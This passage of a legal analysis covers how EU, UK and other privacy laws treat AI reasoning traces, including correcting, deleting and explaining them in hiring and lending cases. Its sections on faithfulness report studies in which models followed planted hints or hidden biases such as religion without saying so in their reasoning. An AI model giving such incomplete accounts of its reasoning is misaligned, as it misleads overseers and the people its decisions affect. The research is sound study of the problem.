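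A rejected hypothesis is misleading without the rejection. A search of stored traces for "ill" might return only the question of whether a person is ill, and a summary might include the fact that the model considered an illness but omit that it ruled one out. A company that quotes or summarises such a passage should include the model's conclusion.

The guess is the hardest to classify. The European regulators' 2018 guidelines on profiling, which the EDPB has endorsed, discuss a medical computer system that puts a patient in a group likely to get heart disease. The profile isn't necessarily inaccurate even if the patient never gets the disease, because it states only a likelihood. The patient can still add a statement to it.

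A provider could make a similar argument about the applicant, since the model wrote only "probably". That argument holds while the employer keeps the trace to find out why the agent avoided Thursdays, because the employer then needs a record of the wrong guess. But if the agent later uses the same trace to decide whether she could manage a job with long hours, the employer is using the guess as information about her health, and the guess is inaccurate for that purpose.

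The Court's remark about the examiner's comments also applies to reasoning summaries. If a summary changes "probably having treatment" to "is having treatment", it doesn't accurately record what the model wrote, and the applicant can ask for a correction. In principle she could make the same complaint about a reasoning trace that misrepresents how the model reached its answer, but she would find it very hard to prove what produced the answer.

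She may need evidence for any correction. In *Deldits* (2025), about the gender recorded for a refugee in Hungary, the CJEU accepted that a person may have to provide relevant and sufficient evidence that the data is wrong, but not proof of surgery. To disprove the guess, the applicant might have to show her prospective employer a letter about her father's treatment. Asking for deletion because the employer no longer needs the trace would be less intrusive.

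### The complaint about a murder that never happened

The best-known European complaint about a false AI statement concerns an answer ChatGPT gave to Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, when he asked it who he was. ChatGPT replied that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering two of his sons and trying to murder the third. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime, but the reply correctly gave his home town and number of sons. OpenAI sent him a standard reply when he complained, according to noyb (2025), which filed a complaint for him with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025.

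The complaint rests on the accuracy principle alone. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and to "fine-tune" the model (train it further) so that it gives accurate results about him. It also asked for a temporary restriction on processing his data and suggested a fine. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI said the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that it had since made more accurate by adding online search. noyb had acknowledged in the complaint that search might make the error less likely to recur, but pointed out that the original conversation still existed.

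noyb wanted Norway to handle the case, arguing that OpenAI's Irish office mainly did sales work and had no real power over the model. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is nevertheless now the lead authority. In late November 2026, noyb still listed the case as pending, and the last entry in its record was from June 2025. noyb's 2024 complaint about a public figure's date of birth has also moved to Ireland, and was still open after two years and five months, according to noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*. In that case OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date, saying that correction was impossible, as The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) reported from noyb's account.

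So no regulator has decided either complaint, and a decision might not settle how the law treats traces. Holmen could complain because he saw the answer, but if a model's hidden trace wrongly suggests that someone committed a crime, that person may never find out.

### False statements that read as fact

In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Meyerdierks and Jansen ask whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data at all. They answer that it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. On that test, the murder claim would be personal data because ChatGPT presented it as a report of real events, while a story in which Holmen fights a dragon presumably would not be.

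The test is sensible for obvious fiction, but a trace contains many statements that are neither factual claims nor fiction. "Suppose Tomas has debts" is a hypothesis about a real man, and the model may act on it two lines later. If such a sentence weren't personal data, Tomas would lose every protection for it, including security and access. The CJEU gave much the same reason in *Nowak* for treating examination answers as personal data. It would be better to treat the hypothesis as personal data and consider its wording when deciding whether it is inaccurate.

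### A trace that the customer can't edit

The employer may agree that the guess about the applicant is wrong but be unable to change it, because the provider rejects altered encrypted strings. Anthropic's rules also make the surrounding conversation difficult to correct.

Suppose the agent has produced ten blocks of encrypted reasoning, and the applicant's message came just before the third. The employer removes the mention of hospital appointments from the message. Anthropic tells developers who remove personal data this way to remove every later block of reasoning too, so the employer has to delete blocks three to ten. This removes the guess, along with anything the agent had worked out in those blocks about rooms and interviewers.

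If the employer leaves the later blocks in place on one of Anthropic's newer models, they no longer match the conversation. The request then fails, unless the developer has set the API to ignore those blocks. The API never changes the customer's own records, so the guess stays in the employer's database until the employer's software removes it.

While the agent is waiting for a tool result, Anthropic requires the customer to return the agent's reasoning complete and unmodified, so an employer that wants to delete the guess at that point would probably have to restart the task. Between tasks, the employer can leave out earlier reasoning, but it cannot remove a block that lies between two it keeps.

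Anthropic introduced the check to prevent distillation. It says a customer could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the part of the conversation before a block. The check applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four other models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. The difficulty for privacy is a side effect, and a business customer can't get an exemption by showing that it has good reasons for editing.

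The provider could in theory decrypt the block, change the sentence and encrypt it again, but the record would then be false, because it would contain reasoning the model never wrote.

### Deletion, an attached correction or a new run

The employer has three practical remedies, all of which work with encrypted traces.

| Remedy | What happens to the wrong guess | Evidence left | Most suitable for |
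|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | It disappears, if the company finds every copy | None | A finished task with no dispute |
| Attached correction | It stays, with the correction beside it | The whole original trace | A disputed decision |
| Regeneration | It stays in the old trace until someone deletes that too | Both versions, if the company keeps the old one | A task that is still in progress |

Adding a correction suits the encrypted trace best, because Anthropic allows customers to add to a conversation. The employer could add the sentence "The Thursday appointments are her father's," which resembles the supplementary statement that Article 16 allows. However, the model still receives its earlier guess along with the correction and might give the guess some weight.

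Regeneration avoids this because the employer starts a new conversation with the corrected facts, and the model reasons again without seeing the guess. The new trace may contain new mistakes, and it can't explain the earlier decision. An employer that presented it to the applicant as the original would mislead her.

The right remedy therefore depends on what the applicant wants. If the process is still open, she benefits most from having the trace deleted and the agent run again. If she has been rejected and suspects discrimination, deletion would destroy her evidence, so she should ask for restriction instead. The employer would then have to move the trace to where the agent can't read it, since a trace the agent can read is still in use.

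### Copies that deletion has to reach

In 2025, 32 data protection authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests, using answers from 764 controllers. The EDPB described overall compliance as "average". Three of the seven recurring problems it found are directly relevant to reasoning traces: organisations had trouble setting retention periods, deleting data from backups, and properly anonymising data when they used anonymisation as an alternative to deletion.

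For the guess about the applicant's illness, a full deletion would have to cover:

| Copy | Who must act | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's ordinary logs | The provider, on the employer's instructions | Finding the right conversation |
| Provider's misuse records and review samples | The provider, as controller | It may claim an exception |
| Backups | Whoever made them | Removing one record without damaging the rest |
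| Agent's long-term memory | The employer, or the provider on its behalf | The agent may have reworded the guess |
| Reasoning summaries | The employer and any software maker that stores them | They may be in a separate database |
| Encrypted traces | The employer | It can't search them for the guess |
| Queries the agent sent to outside services | Each service | The employer may not know what the agent sent |

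Deleting data from backups is difficult in practice because organisations usually can't edit backups one record at a time. They commonly let old backups expire on a schedule and keep a list of deletions to repeat if a backup is restored. The EDPB says it may issue guidance on what deletion "without undue delay" means for backups.

The employer can delete encrypted traces without reading them, as long as it can tell which conversation they belong to. It should delete all the reasoning from that conversation, because it can't pick out the wrong sentence. Article 19 also requires a controller to tell each recipient, including the outside services, about a correction, erasure or restriction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This is hard to do if the agent keeps no record of its queries.

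Even after a complete deletion, the agent can make the same guess again if the applicant's message is still in the mailbox. The employer could prevent this by storing a note that the appointments aren't hers, but it would then hold more information about her. A note containing only the instruction "do not infer anything from her Thursday appointments" would reveal less.

A court can also order a company to keep data that it would otherwise delete, as happened to OpenAI in 2025.

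### Text already used in training

Training on a trace slightly changes a model's weights, and later training changes them again, so the provider has no separate sentence about Marta to remove. Deleting her trace from the training set keeps it out of the next model but doesn't change the current one.

The provider could retrain the model without her trace, but this would be extremely expensive for one request. Further training could make the model less likely to repeat a particular claim, which is what noyb wants for Holmen. Proving that the information had gone would be hard, because a differently worded question might still produce it. A filter on the model's answers is cheaper but doesn't change the weights. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations*, OpenAI offered only to block data in the date-of-birth case.

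Marta's legal position depends partly on when she acts. If she withdraws her consent, the provider must stop using her trace for training, but the withdrawal doesn't make earlier training unlawful. Any right to have the model changed would then depend on whether its weights still contain personal data about her. If the training was unlawful from the start, the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models says regulators could even order the company to erase the model, although they would have to consider whether that was proportionate. Erasure is unlikely to be proportionate if the only problem is one wrong sentence about one person.

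## Does the law require companies to show a model's reasoning?

EU law doesn't generally require a company to display a model's raw reasoning trace, but a company must tell people how it uses their data and, in some cases, explain a decision. These duties apply to different organisations and in different situations.

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing people about the use of their data (GDPR Articles 12 to 14) | The controller | Everyone whose data it processes, with some exceptions | May 2018 |
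| Explaining an automated decision (GDPR Articles 15(1)(h) and 22) | The controller that makes the decision | A person who asks about a decision that a machine alone made and that significantly affects them | May 2018 |
| Explaining a decision based on high-risk AI (AI Act Article 86) | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system | A person whom the decision significantly affects, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | August 2026 on paper, but probably December 2027 in practice |

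Suppose Marta asks an online lender for 2,000 euros to cover her rent and names Tomas as guarantor. The lender's model reads her bank statements and his credit report, writes a trace and rejects her. No employee looks at the application. The trace includes these sentences:

- "Her rent was late twice this year."
- "Payments to a cancer clinic suggest she may be off work for months."
- "The guarantor has missed three card payments."

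The rejection letter says only that she doesn't meet the lender's criteria.

The lender must give Marta a privacy notice when it collects her data. Because a machine alone makes the decision, the lender must disclose this in the notice and include "meaningful information about the logic involved". But the lender writes the notice before the model processes her application, so the notice can describe the system only in general terms. A good notice would explain that the model writes out its reasoning and how long the lender keeps that reasoning, but it couldn't include what the model concluded from the clinic payments.

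### What counts as an automated decision

Marta can demand an explanation of the rejection itself if it is an automated decision under Article 22. The leading case is the CJEU's *Case C-634/21* (2023), known as *SCHUFA* after a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

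The CJEU rejected that argument. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan if the score was too low. The CJEU held that the score is an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise a borrower might be unable to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would have no duty to give one and the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

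The table applies these conditions to systems that write a trace.

| Situation | Automated decision? |
|---|---|
| The lender's model rejects Marta and software sends the letter | Yes |
| An employee confirms every rejection without reading the application | Probably, because the employee has no real influence |
| Another company's model gives the lender a score, which the lender almost always follows | Yes, and the score itself is the decision |
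| A recruiter reads a model's ranking and the applications, and often disagrees with the model | Probably not |
| An agent avoids Thursdays when it schedules an applicant's interview | Probably not, because the effect on her is too small |

A trace doesn't count as a decision just because it comes before one. But if the model rates Marta's "income stability" in its trace and passes that rating to a bank that relies on it heavily, the rating could be a decision under *SCHUFA*.

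The company that runs the underlying model usually won't owe Marta the explanation. Unlike SCHUFA, which sold its own scores, the company processes her application on the lender's behalf. The lender must explain the result, so it needs a contract that requires the company to give it the necessary information.

The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if Marta doesn't object. The lender can fully automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it, or she explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or her consent, it must let her ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Basing the decision on her health data would also require her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

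### The *Dun & Bradstreet* case

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused to give a woman identified as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because she had failed an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order, claiming trade secrecy.

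In October 2019, an Austrian federal court found that the company had broken the GDPR. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which didn't let her understand how it had arrived at her score. The judgment became final, but the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the company had already done enough, even though it had provided nothing further since the judgment.

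CK went to court again, and the court appointed an expert. The expert thought CK needed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had produced with the same method over a year, so that CK could check this information. She had reason to check, because the information she had received suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the actual assessment had led to her being refused a 10-euro contract.

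On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, which of their data it used and "the procedure and principles actually applied" to that data to reach the result. The purpose is to let people contest the decision, which they can't do effectively without knowing the reasons for it.

A complex formula doesn't meet this standard, because most people couldn't tell from it what had counted against them. The Court said that a detailed description of every step isn't concise and intelligible enough either. But a controller can't use a system's complexity as a reason for refusing to explain it. For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data.

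Sending Marta the raw trace as the lender's explanation probably wouldn't satisfy Article 15(1)(h), even if every word were true, because three thousand words of reasoning are much like a detailed description of every step. The phrase "actually applied" also means that a short, readable account isn't enough if it is false.

### How an authority or court weighs trade secrets

Austrian law generally excluded access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule, because the competing interests need weighing in each case.

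The data protection authority or court that receives the disputed information therefore decides how much the person needs to see to exercise her rights, and whether disclosure would harm the company disproportionately. It can order full or partial disclosure, but the *CRIF* rule against withholding everything still applies. The same procedure applies to information about other people, so a court could read all of Marta's trace, including the sentence about Tomas's card payments, and release only the parts she needs.

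Inside Privacy's summary of the ruling emphasises that companies don't have to disclose the algorithm itself. Three of the four people who wrote the post had represented Dun & Bradstreet in the case. The summary is correct, but a company may find it harder to explain how the algorithm assessed one person's application than to disclose the algorithm.

### Decisions that a person makes with AI

Many lenders and employers leave the final decision to a member of staff. If that person really decides, Article 22 doesn't apply, so a rejected applicant has no right to an explanation under *Dun & Bradstreet*. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap.

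The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, requires the deployer to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This requirement covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. These include systems for recruitment and assessing creditworthiness, according to the law firm Cobalt. The main exception is for safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and water supply, according to another firm, Steptoe.

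Article 86 applies only if other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The research programme AlgoSoc concludes that the article matters only to people who can't get an explanation under the GDPR. Marta would therefore use the GDPR against the online lender. A job applicant could use Article 86 if a recruiter had considered a model's ranking before rejecting her.

Whether she can do so yet is debatable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the July amendments postponed the logging duties but kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* doesn't postpone, so on this reading the right already exists.

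But the Chapter III rules that classify a system as high-risk are among the postponed provisions. An employer can argue that its ranking system won't legally be high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 can't apply to it yet. That is probably the better argument, although a rejected applicant loses little by asking for an explanation now.

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that *Dun & Bradstreet* should guide the interpretation of Article 86. Inside Privacy expects courts to take the ruling into account. BEUC wants explanations detailed enough for people to recognise a breach of the AI Act, and wants deployers to provide them without waiting for a request.

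The wording gives BEUC only limited support. A deployer could describe the "main elements" of a decision without revealing, for example, that nobody had checked the system for bias. BEUC's broader list of what people should learn includes the data used and how the system reached its result, but it doesn't mention reasoning traces either.

### Raw trace, summary or tested factors

The lender could give Marta the raw trace, a reasoning summary, or a separate account of the factors that changed the result.

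| Disclosure | What Marta might read | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | "Payments to a cancer clinic suggest she may be off work for months." | It can contain guesses that the letter omits | It is long, exposes Tomas and may not give the real reasons |
| Reasoning summary | "Considered payment history, income stability and the guarantor's record." | It is short | It may omit the guess about her health, and repeats any false reasons in the trace |
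| Tested factors | "Without the two late rent payments, we would probably have approved the loan." | It tells her what made a difference | It covers only the factors that the lender tested |

The account of tested factors is closest to what the CJEU suggested for CK. The lender produces this account by changing one fact in Marta's application and running the model again. A model can give different answers to the same input, so the lender should run each version several times.

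Suppose the model rejects her unchanged application in 19 of 20 runs. It rejects the application in 4 runs when the lender removes the late rent payments, 12 when it removes the clinic payments, and 18 when it replaces Tomas with a guarantor who has a clean record. The late rent mattered most, and Tomas's record hardly mattered. The clinic payments also made a difference, which suggests that the lender based its decision partly on health data.

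These tests can mislead too. Removing the clinic payments makes Marta look richer as well as healthier, so a better test would replace them with equal payments to a furniture shop. Two facts may matter only in combination. To run the tests, the lender also needs the model version that made the decision, which the provider may have withdrawn by the time Marta asks.

### Tests with planted hints

A raw trace is faithful if it gives the real reasons for a decision. In 2025, Anthropic tested faithfulness by asking a model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The hint might be a remark that an expert favoured that answer, or an answer key in the question's metadata. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a faithful trace should have mentioned the hint.

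*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces were faithful only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer, so a long trace isn't necessarily a more faithful one.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't consistently more faithful.

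The share of hints acknowledged in the traces also depended on the kind of hint. It was 79.4% for hints that came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% for hints in which the researchers told the model that it had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost double the figure in Anthropic's test. Young suggests that this is because his hints were more explicit, he defined acknowledgement more broadly, and the model may have changed. Scoring the same cases with a second method also made a large difference, raising the overall rate to 82.6% and Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. Marta can't use these results to work out how likely her own trace is to be faithful, but they show that omissions are common across models from many companies.

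### Hidden factors in loan and hiring decisions

A model's stated reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found, for example, that models sometimes argued for the same answer to two contradictory questions. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

The most relevant study for Marta is *Biases in the Blind Spot* by Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026). They tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. For each attribute, such as gender or religion, another model wrote two versions of an application meant to differ only in that attribute.

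The researchers then looked for attributes that changed the acceptance rate by a statistically significant amount but rarely appeared among the stated reasons. They counted an attribute as rarely stated if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the two versions got different decisions.

In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women without this appearing in their responses, and the hidden effects were mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points. In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, but only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed cited religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, Claude treated the applicant's debt as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by his creditworthiness in the other.

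An applicant who saw only the rejection would see a coherent financial argument and have no reason to suspect that religion had played a part. She would need the other version of the application to notice the problem.

The study has limits. The rewritten applications may have differed in more than the intended attribute, although the researchers discarded 42% of the candidate attributes after a quality check. All seven models date from 2025. An average effect of 3.7 points also doesn't prove that religion decided any particular case. To find out, the lender would have to rerun that person's application.

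### How a readable trace can be false

A model can draw on the original application as well as the trace when it writes an answer, so a fact in the application can affect the answer even if the trace never mentions it. A fact can also change how the trace presents other facts, as religion apparently did with the applicant's debt. And a model may settle on an answer early, then use the rest of the trace to justify it. In all these cases, the trace could give a false explanation of the result even if every sentence in it were true.

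The best reply is that an imperfect trace can still be useful evidence. For his companion paper *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the traces and answers from his experiment separately for words related to the hint. Among 10,506 cases in which a model had followed the hint, these words appeared only in the trace in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of traces contained them and none of the answers did.

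Keyword searches are crude, because words on Young's lists such as "source" and "evaluation" can appear for other reasons, especially in a long trace. But the difference is large enough to suggest that a person who sees only the answer misses a lot.

A trace is therefore better evidence that a factor may have affected a decision than that it didn't. If Marta's trace mentions the cancer clinic, she has good reason to ask the lender to test whether it affected the result, but if the clinic isn't mentioned, she can't conclude that her illness made no difference.

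### The case for mandatory display

The strongest argument for making companies display the trace is that any other explanation comes from the company whose decision is in dispute. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK information that suggested good credit, although its actual assessment was the opposite. Marta's lender could test her rent payments and leave out the clinic. The trace existed before she complained, so the lender didn't write it to defend itself.

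Marta may also notice mistakes that the lender wouldn't think to test for. She might know that one of the "late" rent payments was an early payment for the following month. The trace already exists, whereas testing factors takes expertise and computing time that a small lender may not have. If the law required lenders to show the trace after every automated rejection, Marta would see it without having to know it existed and ask for it.

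### The case for explanation without display

Someone who accepts all this could still object to using the trace as the explanation, because Marta would naturally take it for the model's real reasons. She might spend weeks disputing the sentence about the clinic when the real reason was her late rent, or give up because the trace sounded fair. She needs an explanation that helps her contest the decision, and a false one could make that harder.

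Tomas also has a strong objection, because he didn't agree to let his sister read about his missed card payments when he agreed to be a guarantor. The lender could redact that sentence, but it would have to check the trace of every rejected applicant, and the filters that researchers have tested miss many private details. If the lender tests factors instead, it can tell Marta that a different guarantor wouldn't have helped, without revealing what is in Tomas's credit report. This doesn't protect him completely, because if a different guarantor would have changed the result, telling Marta so would suggest that something was wrong with his record.

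Requiring companies to show traces would also give them an incentive to train their models to write more presentable ones, which is the monitoring problem that OpenAI raised in 2024.

On balance, the case against routinely showing a model's reasoning is stronger, provided that companies have to test the factors that worry the applicant as well as those they choose themselves. The GDPR doesn't expressly give Marta a right to demand a particular test, but she can ask the lender whether her illness affected the result and complain to the data protection authority if the answer is evasive.

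She can separately use the right to a copy to request the statements about her in the trace. If the lender claims that the rest is secret, the procedure from *Dun & Bradstreet* lets the authority or a court read the trace and compare it with the lender's explanation. This works only if someone still has a readable trace or can decrypt one.

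## How do laws outside the European Union treat it?

The privacy laws compared here would all treat at least some guesses about a person as personal information. They differ more on whether the person can see a guess, how long a company may keep it, and what the company must explain when a machine makes a decision.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, with almost the same definition of personal data. CJEU judgments from before 2021 still carry authority there, but UK courts don't have to follow later ones, including *CRIF*, *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet*. *Nowak*, on the examiner's comments, predates 2021, so it still supports treating a model's guess as personal data.

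The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made two changes that matter for traces. One is that a person who makes an access request is entitled only to what the controller can find through a "reasonable and proportionate search". The EU's right to a copy has no such general limit.

The other change concerns automated decisions. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The new rules don't apply to earlier decisions.

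A UK lender can now let a model reject Marta's loan application without her consent, and without showing that automation is necessary for a contract. But stricter conditions still apply to decisions based even partly on special category data, such as health data. If the model guessed that cancer treatment would keep her off work, and that guess influenced the result, the lender probably broke the law, perhaps without knowing it had used health data.

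### What a UK lender must explain

*What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) is draft guidance from the UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). It requires an explanation of the particular decision, so a lender can't just repeat its privacy notice. The ICO suggests that a loan applicant might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The lender must provide this without waiting for a request, whereas in the EU Marta would have to ask.

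The ICO also recommends an audit trail of the key decision points. If the system considered alternatives, the organisation should understand why the system didn't prefer them. A reasoning trace can resemble such a record, because models often write out several options and reject all but one. But the trace may not reflect how the model reached its decision, so the lender shouldn't copy reasons from it without testing them.

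Sending her the whole trace wouldn't be enough either. The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026), another part of the draft, advises against overly technical explanations and requires clear and plain language.

### The ICO on AI agents

In January 2026 the ICO published a report on AI agents, describing it as early-stage thinking that should not be treated as guidance. The report's main chapter, *Data protection and privacy risks*, covers inferred data in more detail than most official documents. The ICO warns that agents can rapidly infer and create new personal information, and that this may count as profiling. An agent may also infer special category data while pursuing an unrelated purpose, as the recruiter's agent did when it looked for interview dates. The ICO says organisations should assess beforehand whether this could happen. If it could, they should either have a legal basis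 for the inference and tell people about it, or consider technical limits on what the agent can infer.

The ICO mentions chain of thought only as a technique that can improve accuracy, and adds that the models still predict text by probability. It doesn't discuss whether companies should keep the text this produces. It does say that if an agent documents its own decisions, the documentation would need to be "readable, verifiable and accurate". An encrypted trace isn't readable to the business customer that holds it. A reasoning summary is readable, but the customer can't verify it without the original.

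The ICO's report also shows how a mistake can outlast the record that contained it. In its example, a lettings company's AI agent assesses a prospective tenant using incorrect information. A future agent might draw on a vast number of datasets and add its own inferences, which would make the original error and its effects hard to find. Deleting one trace would not help the tenant if the agent had already passed its conclusion to another system.

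### Later UK guidance

The ICO has since asked companies for evidence about AI agents. In *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, Rijo (2026) counts 30 requests in the call for evidence, eight of them on transparency. The ICO asked about post-task summaries, audit trails showing what an agent did and with whose data, and tamper-evident logs, which reveal any later alteration.

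A company can keep such a log and still comply with the storage limitation rule, which also applies in the UK, if it deletes the personal details and keeps an entry showing that it deleted them. It is harder to decide whether the log should contain the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The call for evidence closed on 20 November and creates no binding rules.

The ICO will use the answers in a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which it was still preparing in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising dated 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The UK rules on automated decisions are in force, but much of the detail is still in draft.

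### California and internally generated guesses

The *California Consumer Privacy Act* gives residents a right to know what personal information a business has collected about them. Bonta and Lee (2022) wrote in *Opinion No. 20-303* that this right also covers conclusions the business itself draws about them, unless an exception applies. Rob Bonta is the state's attorney general, so courts are likely to give the opinion weight, but it doesn't bind them.

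The opinion sets two conditions. The business must have drawn the inference from a type of information listed in the Act, and must use it to create a profile of the person. The first is easy to meet, since the list includes employment information, online activity and even other inferences. The source can be public or private.

The second condition could exclude some sentences in a trace. Bonta and Lee give the example of a business that works out a customer's nine-digit postcode to deliver a parcel, then deletes the postcode. The business hasn't used the postcode to predict anything about the customer, so it doesn't have to disclose it.

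The recruiter's employer would have a weak case for excluding the guess about the applicant's illness on the same ground, that the agent used it only to choose a date. A serious illness is a personal characteristic, unlike a postcode, and the employer has kept the trace. The Act's general definition also covers any information that "relates to" or "describes" a person, and its list of examples isn't exhaustive. The employer would have a stronger case for excluding a hypothesis that the model rejected two lines later, although in the EU that hypothesis would be personal data whether or not anyone used it in a profile.

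Bonta and Lee distinguish an algorithm from its "individualized products". A business may keep the algorithm secret but normally has to disclose what it concluded about the person. It can withhold an inference if it proves that the inference is a trade secret, but a blanket claim isn't enough. EU courts give trade secrets less protection, because they weigh even a real one against the person's right of access.

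### California's 2024 amendment

In 2024 California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 1008, which took effect on 1 January 2025. It clarifies that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", and gives the example of AI systems that can output personal information. This answers part of the question that divided Hamburg's data protection authority and the EDPB, because a Californian business can't argue that weights by their nature can't contain personal information. But the law doesn't treat every model as containing personal information, or specify how a business should find one person's information among billions of numbers.

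The same list includes encrypted files, which matter more for stored reasoning. An employer that holds an encrypted trace can't claim that encryption alone puts the trace outside the Act. It could still argue that it can't link the contents to anyone, but that would be difficult while the trace is part of a conversation about a named applicant.

### California's rules on retention and automated decisions

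A Californian business must tell people how long it intends to keep each category of personal information, or how it decides that period. It must not keep the information longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose it disclosed. Under the state's 2025 regulations, an access request can cover information collected more than 12 months earlier, so a business may have to search years of stored reasoning traces.

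Those regulations also cover automated decision-making technology, which the National Law Review describes as technology that makes decisions without human involvement. They apply to decisions to provide or deny loans, housing, education, work or health care. If a person asks, a business must explain the technology's purpose, its logic and the outcome for that person, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). People can also opt out in some cases.

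The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part, according to *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), an announcement by the CPPA, the state's privacy agency. The law firm Skadden gave the compliance deadline as 1 April 2027, but the agency's date is safer to follow.

An agent that only schedules an interview wouldn't fall under these rules. One that rejects applicants with no human involvement would.

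### Turkey, China and Brazil

Turkey's data protection authority published a document on AI agents in March 2026. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the authority warns that an agent can draw more sensitive conclusions from seemingly limited data by combining it with other sources. Companies should therefore consider what an agent can generate as well as what they put into it. The authority also notes that when several agents work together, it may be impossible to tell which one produced a decision or what data it used. The summary mentions logging only in the firm's own advice to companies, so it gives no sign that the authority expects them to store reasoning.

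Turkey's binding rules are in its general data protection law. People can ask for information about how their data is processed and object to a harmful result that comes solely from automated analysis. Companies must delete data once the reason for processing it ends, and those required to have a deletion policy must delete expired data at least every six months. This should include old encrypted reasoning traces, if the policy covers them.

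China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI deal with logs more directly. A provider that serves the public may not unlawfully retain prompts and "usage records" that could identify the user. The measures don't define usage records, so it is unclear whether the term covers reasoning. They also protect Marta, the user, better than Tomas, whom she only mentions. He would have to rely on China's general privacy law, which allows companies to keep personal information only for the shortest time necessary. A separate cybersecurity law requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months, but those logs record network operations and security incidents, which a reasoning trace normally doesn't.

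Brazil's data protection law lets a person request a review of a fully automated decision, and the company must explain its criteria and procedures, subject to commercial secrecy. The law is most useful when a company withholds the explanation on that ground, because the data protection authority may then audit the system for discrimination. An official could see the model's stored reasoning during the audit, even if the person never does.

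### The five jurisdictions compared

| Jurisdiction | Are guesses covered? | Can the person obtain them? | How long may a company keep them? | What must it explain about an automated decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes | Yes, after a reasonable and proportionate search | As long as the purpose requires | The reasons for that decision, without a request |
| California | Yes, if part of a profile, and possibly otherwise | Yes, unless they are trade secrets | As long as reasonably necessary for the disclosed purpose | Purpose, logic and outcome, on request, from January 2027 |
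| Turkey | Probably | They can ask for information, but the law doesn't expressly promise a copy | Until the reason for processing ends | No detailed duty, but people can object to a harmful result |
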